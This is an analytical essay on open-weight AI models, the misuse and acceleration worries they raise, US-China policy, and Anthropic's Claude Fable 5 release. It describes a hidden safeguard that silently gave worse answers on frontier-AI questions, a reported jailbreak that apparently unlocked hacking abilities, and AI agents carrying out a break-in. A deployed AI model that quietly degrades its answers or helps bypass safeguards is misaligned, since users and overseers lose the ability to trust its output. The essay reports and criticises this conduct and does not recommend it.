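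China's president, Xi Jinping, called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in July. Companies have more practical reasons for publishing weights. Zixuan Li of Z.ai said in November 2025 that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models". Chan thinks American chip controls make the strategy more attractive. So American efforts to keep China from catching up may have helped produce the open weights that people worried about misuse now complain about.

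The Chinese government has started to put limits on this openness. On 16 October 2026 it proposed requiring export licences for the core technology of the strongest models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out three thresholds, any one of which would be enough:

- **Computing power:** training used at least 10²⁶ calculations, about five times the estimate for the largest Chinese models so far.
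- **Size:** the model has at least two trillion parameters, which only four Chinese models had reached since mid-2024, Kimi K3 among them.
- **Rank:** the model is in the world's top ten on a recognised measure, which might be its overall performance but might also be something as narrow as training efficiency.

The proposal doesn't cover weights that are already public, so companies have a reason to publish quickly. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that hosted access through apps and websites would remain unrestricted, and that the government would take public comments until 15 November. Companies had to begin registering such exports at once.

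Although the Chinese government promotes openness, Uren had expected restrictions since July because of misuse. He thought the government would not long tolerate a supply of powerful models that anybody could strip of safeguards and use to cause chaos. ChinaTalk's analysis of the draft found that the controls on frontier models seemed mainly intended to protect intellectual property, while other parts, such as those on hacking tools, were mainly about state security.

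The exemption for hosted access doesn't settle whether the worry is misuse or a rival's progress, because either would lead to the same rule. A foreign competitor learns less from a hosted model than from its weights, and criminals are easier to monitor when they use a hosted one. ChinaTalk also quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". In Chinese policy too, "national security" can cover both the fear of helping a rival and the fear of attack.

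When Amodei asked the leading laboratories in September 2026 to pace their development, the newspaper China Daily published an opinion piece calling his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks that China takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, Chinese officials might cooperate on misuse but refuse to discuss China's catching up. An American who presents both as safety issues would then risk a refusal on both.

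### Two tracks in November 2026

By November the two governments were dealing with the two worries separately. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026). Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries without buying any chips. Under the new rule, many of those data centres need permission to serve them. The rule is aimed at slowing China's catch-up, and it applies whether or not a company publishes its weights.

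VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) gives an early indication of the rule's effects ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had expected to release its next main model in November and was behind schedule. A source said the restrictions could push the release into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing power. Both predictions come from unnamed people and were made within weeks of the rule.

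Chan told VOA that action against distillation would work sooner, because it disrupts the later training that refines a model, while limits on computing power affect the huge initial training of the next generation. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. If both measures work, they will also delay the next Chinese open weights, as Amodei predicted when he wrote that chip controls indirectly help against misuse. Neither measure affects models that are already public.

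The other track is dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments would start formal talks by November. Bessent later said the talks were meant to protect both countries against shared risks, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. The governments planned to exchange methods for testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. These measures address accidents, misuse and loss of control, and they can work without either side falling behind.

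On 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect, Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Bessent also said America would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

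### When the fear is how a state would use AI

Amodei's first worry is about China catching up, but he fears this because of what the Chinese government would do with powerful AI. He told ChinaTalk that his view would be "completely different" if China had taken a more liberal path, and that his concern was about a form of government and how it would use the technology. If Chinese developers got no faster and China stayed several years behind, it could hardly gain permanent military superiority through AI, so this part of his fear would mostly go away. His worry depends on both catch-up and misuse, so it is no confusion to mention them together.

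But repression depends more on how capable a government's AI is than on whether that government has caught up with its rivals. A government needs better AI than its rivals to dominate them, but it can spy on its own citizens with a model that is two years old. Chip controls might therefore protect other countries for as long as the lead lasts, but only postpone the harm to people in China.

Amodei doubted that open weights would help citizens of an autocracy resist, because he didn't think someone with a model on a flash drive could do much against a government with the biggest computers. Altman hoped in 2015 that many AIs would keep a bad actor in check, but that hope is weakest when the bad actor is a state.

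He did suggest that American companies could share the benefits without handing over weights, by letting people in China use hosted models for drug development or energy and blocking requests about weapons. But this plan has the problem he later complained about, because a Chinese laboratory could use the same kind of account as a Chinese chemist to collect the answers it needs for distillation. A company would have to tell the two apart by how they used the model, which might be possible if the laboratory sent millions of suspicious requests but would be harder if it sent a few thousand.

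The usual replies to misuse worries, such as that the information is already public or that banks can filter out fraud, don't answer this one, because the feared user is an army with its own engineers. A critic could argue instead that the Chinese government would use AI more cautiously than Amodei expects, or that American dominance would be dangerous too. The agreement in Shenzhen is slight evidence that China would be cautious, since it is unwritten and neither side has announced a way to check it. A Chinese official could fear American dominance for the same reasons that Amodei fears China's, and if both governments act on such fears, they push each other to race.

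The measures against the two worries can also conflict. Amodei's plan for testing needs the Chinese government's cooperation, while his chip controls are meant to keep that government weaker. China's Ministry of Commerce condemned the threat of sanctions as "hegemonic behavior" and asked for more dialogue on AI in the same statement. So far the talks have continued despite the chip controls. It is less clear whether China would let foreigners test its strongest models while America withholds the chips needed to build better ones, and neither government has had to face that question yet.

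## Claude Fable 5: what happened when a company gave acceleration as its reason

On 9 June 2026, almost seven weeks before Amodei separated his two worries about Chinese models, his company, Anthropic, made a similar separation when it released Claude Fable 5. The model had different limits for different dangers, and Anthropic gave acceleration as its reason for one of the limits.

Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5 and has the same weights. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who protect important software. It released Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect particular kinds of request.

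### Four limits

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the models, covers four subjects that trigger the new classifiers. The table shows how Anthropic's apps handled a flagged request on release day and after a change the company announced the following evening.

| Subject of the request | Danger | On 9 June | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Misuse | A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered, and the user saw a notice | The same |
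| Biology and chemistry | Misuse | The same as for hacking | The same |
| Distillation | A rival copying Fable 5's abilities | The same as for hacking | The same |
| Building frontier language models | Acceleration | Fable 5 gave a worse answer, and the user saw no notice | Opus 4.8 answers, and the user sees a notice |

Anthropic supported the biology limit with experiments. In one, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to prove much, but a model that can replace a plant-disease specialist might also help someone who wants to destroy crops.

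These limits annoyed many users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the weaker model answered when its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" In a standard coding test, Anthropic found that the safeguards interrupted about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts. But in these cases the user could see what had happened and rephrase the question or use another model.

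### The reason for the hidden limit

The fourth limit covered requests about building frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips or the software that spreads training over many machines. Anthropic could weaken Fable 5's answers by altering the user's request before the model read it, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or adding a small set of specially trained parameters. According to the original wording, which Willison copied before Anthropic changed it, the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

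Nathan Lambert quoted the rest of the passage in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic wrote that it was concerned about speeding up AI development overall, though "uncertain about the severity of these risks". It was particularly worried about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without equally good safeguards. It said it was acting now because of "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". The worry about other developers is closer to a concern about catch-up than about overall speed-up, and the rival it describes is like the careless developer in Alexander's 2015 essay.

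In the same passage, Anthropic noted that "Using Claude to develop competing models already violates our Terms of Service" and argued that enforcing this rule with safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". The argument has merit, since a rule that only honest companies obey gives dishonest ones an advantage. But the terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models no matter how safe the competitor is.

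Anthropic had less evidence for this limit than for the one on biology. It reported in the same system card that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The worry could still be justified, because a model can save a rival laboratory a lot of time without replacing its staff. But Anthropic published no estimate of how much time Fable 5 would save.

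### A visible limit instead of a hidden one

The announcement provoked an outcry, and Anthropic changed the policy late on 10 June. From that week, it would send flagged requests about frontier development to Opus 4.8 and notify the user, and developers using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. In a message to users, reproduced by Willison (2026), the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, which allowed it to release Fable 5 quickly and wrongly flag very few people. Anthropic called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

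Anthropic had not withdrawn the limit. If its explanation is right, the visible version probably catches more honest users by mistake than the hidden one did, although they can now tell when it happens.

A competitor whom the classifier catches also still gets a capable assistant. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5 achieved an average speed-up of about 70 times and Opus 4.8 about 33 times, though Anthropic thought Opus 4.8 could have done better if it had kept trying. The test is narrow, but it suggests that the limit removes only part of the help a rival could get from Anthropic.

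The company's stated reasons also changed. When it revised the system card on 11 June, it dropped the remark about models accelerating their own development from the passage on the limit, but kept the worry about the overall pace and the reference to its terms. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a further reason that a spokesperson gave Fortune. The spokesperson said that America and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries improve their own chips. This reason concerns a rival state catching up, whereas the system card passage concerned developers with poor safeguards in any country.

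Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic mentioned that discouraging other AI companies from using Fable 5 for AI research has a benefit unrelated to misuse or acceleration. It reduces the risk that Claude, if it had harmful goals of its own, would undermine research at companies that relied on it.

### Ng: safety as a weapon against competitors

Andrew Ng, who formerly led the Google Brain research team, made the charge of pretext most directly. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter to readers, Ng (2026) accepted the limits on hacking and bioweapons as well justified. But he wrote that Anthropic had used "'safety' arguments to hinder potential competitors", and that its claim that advances by others were unsafe "rang hollow". He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding people to use its tools to write competing software, or Google forbidding them to research rival search engines.

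He also thought it unfair because Anthropic had benefited from open research. He pointed out that the AI boom began when his former team freely published the design that modern language models depend on.

Anthropic could answer that a rival search engine is not dangerous, whereas a powerful AI system with poor safeguards may be. Ng's comparison works only for a reader who already doubts this danger. His example of the published design can also support the opposite view, because if openness started the boom, someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast has a reason to want less openness.

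Even if Anthropic's stated reason is not a pretext, part of Ng's complaint remains. The limit applies to competitors with good safeguards as well as those without, and Anthropic decides what counts as competition. The company was setting up a programme to give vetted biologists access to the abilities it blocked for everyone else. A similar programme for careful AI developers would fit its stated fear better than a limit on everyone. But it would be awkward to run, because Anthropic would be judging its rivals' safety, which an outside body could do more credibly.

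### Howard: the leader should restrain itself

Jeremy Howard, the fast.ai co-founder who had worried about GPT-2 in 2019, replied to Anthropic that if a company wants to slow the use of AI to improve AI, the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, and everyone else should have access to it. "By definition," he said, "this means the frontier doesn't advance." Anthropic had done the opposite, using its best model for its own research while limiting others' use of it. He expected this to advance the frontier and concentrate power.

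His rule would not stop the frontier from advancing. Suppose three laboratories are six months behind the leader and all start using its model. One of them may then build a better model. It would become the leader and have to stop using its own model, while the others would start using it. The frontier would advance each time a laboratory overtook the leader. The original leader could also keep improving its systems in other ways.

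The rule would also narrow the gap between laboratories, and Bostrom feared that a narrower gap would tempt developers to skip safety work. Anthropic's obvious reply is that its concern was about less careful developers, and Howard's proposal would give them the best available tool. It could add its usual argument that a company that holds back alone lets less careful ones set the pace.

But Howard's objection is strong against the other half of Anthropic's reason, its stated worry about the overall pace of AI development. The company also reported using Mythos 5 extensively in its own daily work, and limiting a few outside customers does nothing to reduce Anthropic's own contribution to that pace. If the overall pace is the worry, the limits are largely the wrong remedy, however sincere the company is.

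Anthropic's explanation for the secrecy made this worse, because it had hidden the limit partly to release its best model sooner, which could add to race pressure. However, Lambert estimated that Anthropic had waited more than two months after training before releasing the model to the public, so it had not simply rushed.

Howard does not want AI to slow down. He added that he would rather open up AI self-improvement and "democratize it as much as possible". Fortune quoted his proposal without this remark and presented him as one of the researchers who complained that Anthropic's move would slow AI development, though he had said that it would advance the frontier.

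### Lambert and Ball: the secrecy

Critics complained most loudly about the hidden limit's effect on honest users. Dean Ball called Anthropic's plan "shockingly hostile", and Lambert called it "appalling". If a model secretly gave worse answers to some of the academics who test what it can do, their published results could be wrong without anyone noticing.

Lambert found the visible limits on hacking and biology frustrating but consistent, and accepted that Anthropic had the right to impose them. He asked why it had not treated AI research the same way. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". He feared that a company might one day go further and let a model silently manipulate a workplace whose use of AI it considered unsafe, though he stressed that Anthropic had not done this.

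Lambert builds open models, so the limit affected his own work. He suspected a commercial motive and described the release as a mix of reasonable safety policies and "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". He argued that the leadership would not have shipped such an unclear filter in an area it claimed to care about if safety had been its overriding priority.

Secrecy can harm a wrongly suspected researcher, who may spend weeks on a bad design after getting a subtly worse answer. A defender of the secrecy could compare it with fraud detection, where a bank doesn't tell a suspected thief which payment raised suspicion because he would change his method. But an honest customer whose card stops working knows to call the bank. Anthropic had also managed to use visible limits for distillation, even though its rivals there were determined to get around them.

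This objection would stand even if nobody doubted Anthropic's motive, and it would apply equally to secret limits on biology. Anthropic effectively conceded it. Within two days Lambert added a note to his essay praising the quick change, which was roughly what he had asked for, but saying it did not fully repair trust. Willison wanted the company to go further and drop this category of refusals altogether, so making the limits visible did not resolve his objection.

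### Evidence about the motive

Anthropic had confidentially applied to sell shares to the public that month, and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. A company in that position gains from keeping competitors away from its best product. One heading in the model's system card calls the limits "competitive use safeguards", although the main passage calls them safeguards for frontier language-model development. The heading may reflect that people at Anthropic thought of the limits partly in terms of competition, or it may be shorthand for the rule in the terms of service.

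There is also some evidence in Anthropic's favour. It had described the same worry in a risk report in February, and had given acceleration as a reason for withholding research as early as 2023. Its terms also already banned competing models, which it told Fortune is standard in the industry, so it hardly needed safety as a pretext for enforcing the ban. But a safety reason makes a ban sound nobler, so this counts only a little.

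No published document shows that the company gave a different reason internally. The evidence is consistent with the company having both motives and seeing no need to choose between them.

### The export order

On 12 June, three days after the release, the American government restricted Fable 5 for a separate reason. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users worldwide.

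Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes a copy of the letter. Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. A jailbreak apparently prompted the order. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that Amazon had told the government about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave access to Mythos's abilities. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

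This reported reason concerns misuse, although the feared users were rival states. A foreign spy agency could use Fable 5 to break into a power company's network without building any AI of its own, so the worry would remain even if no laboratory in China or Russia developed AI any faster. The reason was also unrelated to the limit on frontier development that had caused the outcry days earlier.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and answers the jailbreak claim with an argument about marginal risk. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration, this found a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

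This is the right kind of answer to a fear of misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that officials still thought the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, and the government had not published its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

Many critics of the order, however, talked about acceleration. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze* reports warnings from investors and technology leaders that it gave Chinese open-weight developers time to catch up. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the AI critic Gary Marcus expected it to send Chinese-born researchers home from American laboratories. These would be real drawbacks of the order, but they don't answer Lutnick's stated reason for it, because they don't show that foreign spies had no use for Fable 5.

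Ball called the order "cartoonish" because the same administration was willing to export advanced chips to China. The comparison is better than it looks, since chips help a country run AI models as well as build them. He also speculated that people worried about human extinction, perhaps including some at Anthropic, might welcome the order because it could slow AI down.

Anthropic's reaction gives little support to that guess. It objected that requiring every company to recall models over such narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It seemed to consider this plainly unacceptable, three days after expressing concern about the overall pace of AI development. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because laboratories can keep developing models they don't release, and Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases through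 a fair legal process. Still, a company that mainly wanted AI to slow down might have mentioned that a halt had some advantages.

Lutnick had imposed the controls because of misuse. When he lifted them on 30 June, he said that two weeks of work with Anthropic had helped to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". Anthropic restored access the next day.

### What changed when Anthropic named acceleration

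Naming the reason did make the argument clearer. Ng and Lambert could accept the limits on hacking and biology while attacking the one on AI development, because Anthropic had given a different reason for it. Neither tried to refute the acceleration worry by saying that criminals had no use for software that trains language models. Howard could test the remedy against its stated purpose and find a real weakness.

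But most critics did not argue about whether Fable 5 would speed up careless developers, or by how much. Willison said the justification felt "pretty science-fiction" and turned to the secrecy, while Ng and Lambert turned to motive. Anthropic encouraged this by publishing no estimate of the effect and by adding reasons over time. By 11 June, Fortune's headline was about requests rejected for "national security concerns", a phrase that covers both misuse and catch-up.

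Being open about misuse does not prevent suspicion either. Some observers thought the export order punished Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Ng quoted Altman's joke that Anthropic announces a bomb and then sells the bomb shelter, which implies that even its warnings about hacking are marketing. But a limit on hacking blocks criminals and security researchers, most of whom don't compete with Anthropic. A limit on frontier development blocks its competitors by design, and both a sincere company and a cynical one would adopt it.

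Anthropic could make its stated reason more believable by doing something a purely commercial company would avoid. It could let an outside body decide which competitors are careful enough to use Fable 5 without the limit, or publish measurements of how much the model helps a rival laboratory. Accepting some limit on its own use of Mythos 5 would be a greater sacrifice and would answer Howard's objection more directly. Until Anthropic does something like this, people who distrust it have little reason to believe that the limit is about safety, even though the company said so openly.

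## What the evidence shows about misuse and about speed

Researchers have run experiments on misuse, and several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones. But nobody seems to have measured how much publishing weights speeds up AI development, so claims about that still rest largely on arguments about incentives. If Anthropic had tried to estimate how much Claude Fable 5 would help a rival, it would have found few studies to use.

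### Biology: what novices managed in a laboratory

In October 2023 Anjali Gopal and colleagues reported an exercise in which participants posed as attackers and used two versions of Llama 2 to try to learn how to obtain a dangerous virus. Meta's version usually refused to help, but another version that no longer refused harmful requests gave some participants nearly all the key information. The researchers concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would give more people the means to acquire biological weapons, however good the safeguards.

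The next month, a pseudonymous writer called 1a3orn objected that the exercise had no control group. Nobody had given the same task to people with only a search engine, so there was no way to tell what Llama 2 had added. 1a3orn was asking for evidence of marginal risk, a few months before Kapoor and colleagues set out their method for assessing it. The objection didn't prove that the model had added nothing. The exercise also tested only whether people could find information, and a person with good instructions may still fail in the laboratory.

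*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial run in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody told them what steps to follow or which materials to choose. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

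The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks, the first of which was growing cells and keeping them alive.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Rate the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Completed the cell task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell task, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

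AI made no detectable difference to the main result, since a gap of one person could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at the cell task, but the difference was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly. The AI group also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues monitored 22 steps within the tasks, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

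After seeing how few people succeeded, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. For the three central tasks together, the range was 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, that range means about 5% to 16% would succeed with it.

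The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. Its null result is therefore weak evidence that AI does not help novices, though the pooled estimate is fair evidence that mid-2025 models did not help them enormously.

The participants' behaviour suggests why the help was limited. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. In one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, an error that an experienced biologist would recognise but a novice may not, so the trial is weak evidence about skilled attackers. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case. However, they gave participants a laboratory and its supplies,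 which a real attacker would have to obtain.

All the AI models in the trial were closed, but their developers' safety classifiers were switched off, so participants who used them had roughly what someone would get from an equally capable open model without safeguards. Open models have now reached that level, at least in general ability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many tests into a single score, Kimi K2.6, published by Moonshot in April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5, which the trial's AI group received for the last two weeks, scores 150. The difference is well within the margin of error, but a similar score on a general index doesn't guarantee similar skill in biology.

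The leading models have improved a great deal since then, and there seems to be no published trial of this kind with models from 2026. A better trial would be larger and would divide novices into three groups: one with only the internet, one with a current open model whose refusals had been removed, and one with a hosted model and its normal safeguards. Comparing the first two groups would show what the open model adds to the internet, and comparing the last two would show what its release adds to the access people already have. A second trial with trained biologists would test whether AI helps them more than it helps novices. Governments would still have to decide how large an increase they could accept.

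### Hacking: a few months to prepare

Hacking is easier to study, because researchers can let a model attack a simulated network without endangering anybody. Britain's AI Security Institute published the fullest public comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It tested two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that performed about as well.

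One test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a technically minded amateur could solve to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. On these, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months before, and V4-Pro matched one from five months before. The other test was a set of simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step without help. In one of these, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time.

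AISI concluded that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It regarded the simulated networks as the weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. They also lacked human defenders and alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company such as a bank. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from this result whether open models would match the unusually large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

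CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, broadly agreed. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the American leaders in the joint British and American test, but outperformed GLM-5.2. It also reported that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's index of hacking skills and found that a newer model, GLM-5.3, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This doesn't show that the gap had widened since July, because AISI and Epoch used different tests.

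For someone worried about misuse, the lag is the warning period that Lambert called a blessing. Its length does not show how many organisations will use that time or how much damage criminals will do afterwards.

AISI's figures also weaken the reassurance that powerful open models would be too expensive for most attackers. Lambert had guessed that a model the size of Mythos might cost $10,000 a day to run. Models that people can download now are much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These estimates use advertised prices, so actual costs may differ.

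Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, reports that the open model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers have always been able to learn where a flaw is from its published fix, but a cheap model leaves users less time to install the fix. Measuring what the open weights added would require comparing GLM-5.3 with a skilled person using ordinary tools, and with a hosted model that refuses some requests.

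### Documented harm

The clearest documented harm from open models is still fake sexual images of real people, which Kapoor and colleagues identified in 2024. There is much less documented harm from open text models. Researchers linked to the Chinese army adapted Llama, but the reports of their work described no damage done with it. OpenAI's own agents carried out the most prominent AI break-in of 2026, at Hugging Face.

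This comparison may make open models look safer than they are, because companies can watch for misuse only on models they host. When hackers run a model on their own computers, investigators may never find out which model they used, or that they used AI at all. OpenAI's search for misuse of GPT-2 had the same weakness.

A small increase in crime would be especially hard to notice. In July Zvi guessed there was a 10% chance people would regret the release of Kimi K3 and a 2% chance it would prove a rather serious mistake. He thought the most likely outcome was a modest rise in ordinary trouble. Dean Ball also thought that models this capable made the world a little more dangerous, but not enough for people to notice. Counting disasters will not show whether they were right, because both mainly expected smaller harms.

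Police and security companies could collect better evidence by recording which model an attacker used whenever they recover a computer or get records from a hosting company. Researchers could then compare the number of successful attacks before and after the release of a strong open model. They would need to account for other changes over the same period, for example by checking whether attacks rose most in the areas where the new model was strongest.

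### What a lag says about speed

The most widely used figures about speed measure the distance between open and closed models. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models were on average three months behind on its general index, a gap of about seven points. In May 2026 it reported that the average gap since January was four months, or eight points. The researcher Sebastian Raschka made a similar comparison in December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculating how many days had passed since a closed model first reached the score of the latest open one.

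| Published | Source | What the comparison covers | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about assembling furniture | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
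| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo | 93 days and 177 days |

The lag depends on the test, and probably on how well developers prepared for it. Zvi thought that Kimi K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical use, so well-known tests may understate the lag. The trend is also unsettled. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the general gap as narrowing over two years to between four and eight months, while Epoch's two averages show it widening slightly.

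A short lag shows that the developers of open models stay close behind the leaders, not that the field as a whole is moving faster. Suppose the best closed models improve by 10 points a year and the open ones follow four months later. If both groups improved by 20 points a year instead, the lag would still be four months, even though people who fear acceleration would have more reason to worry.

A short lag behind the leading models does not show that publishing weights caused the catch-up. Moonshot would be just as close to Anthropic if it had kept Kimi K3 private. To show that openness helped, a researcher would have to find a developer that started from someone else's weights and got closer to the leading models than its own resources would have allowed. DeepSeek's use of components from Llama is a possible example, but nobody has estimated how many months this saved.

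Publishing a model's weights could speed up progress at the frontier if researchers use them to make discoveries or if competitors hurry in response. It could also slow progress if investors spend less on the next model because a free one takes away its customers.

### Research that builds on published weights

Zvi thinks there is a straightforward case that open models speed up the frontier because they let everyone build on everything, and that this mattered historically. But the improvements volunteers made to LLaMA in 2023 mostly spread existing abilities.

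The leading companies usually have better models of their own, so they have less to learn from somebody else's weights and may learn more from the methods. Moonshot claimed that two design changes in Kimi K3, together with better training, made it about 2.5 times as efficient as the previous generation at turning computing power into ability. If that is true and other laboratories adopt the changes, the whole field will benefit. But Moonshot could publish the methods without the weights, or the weights without fully describing the methods.

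Open weights could matter more for research if AI models come to do much of it. Even then, a developer would normally prefer a stronger hosted model. An open one becomes valuable when the company hosting the stronger model refuses to help, as Anthropic did when it limited Fable 5's usefulness for frontier development. So the more companies restrict such use, the more a good open model would speed up the rivals they shut out.

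Historians of the field could trace the origins of the methods that the leading laboratories use now and count how many depended on experiments with published weights. The laboratories would have to disclose which methods they use, and most of them keep that secret.

### Hurrying in response

The best-known competitive response followed DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. Zvi writes that the release forced other laboratories to show users their models' reasoning, as DeepSeek did, and to launch various models and features sooner than planned. This is a close observer's judgement, and he does not cite any laboratory's plans.

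Even if he is right, publishing the weights was probably not the main cause. Zvi attributes the excitement partly to a free app with a clean design, a misleading story that the model had cost only $6 million, and lucky timing just before several American releases. DeepSeek could have had all of these without publishing the weights. Openness did add to the excitement, since some people took R1 as proof that open models would win.

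Releasing a model sooner is also different from inventing it sooner. A company that launches a finished model a month early has not advanced its research by a month, but it may have cut a month of safety testing, which is what people who worry about race pressure fear most. This form of acceleration can therefore do harm even if frontier research doesn't speed up.

To measure whether one laboratory's release speeds up others, an outside body would need to know when each laboratory had planned to release a model, when it did so, and how long it spent on testing. It could then check whether these dates moved after a rival's release, and whether they moved more when the rival published its weights. The laboratories already have this information, and evaluators working inside them could publish a summary without revealing how the models work.

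### Ball and Stout on investment

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Dean Ball commented on the model in a post on X. He wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", meaning capital expenditure on chips, data centres and other expensive equipment. He was surprised that people who call themselves accelerationists were so excited about them. onusoz (2026) reposted the full text with a sarcastic remark about cartels being good for progress.

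*The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) describes how Ball clarified his position when people challenged him. He thought open models spread AI about as well as closed ones but slow the development of better AI, because a company won't spend billions of dollars on a new model if a free one soon does the same job. In the end, he thought, perhaps only governments would pay for frontier models.

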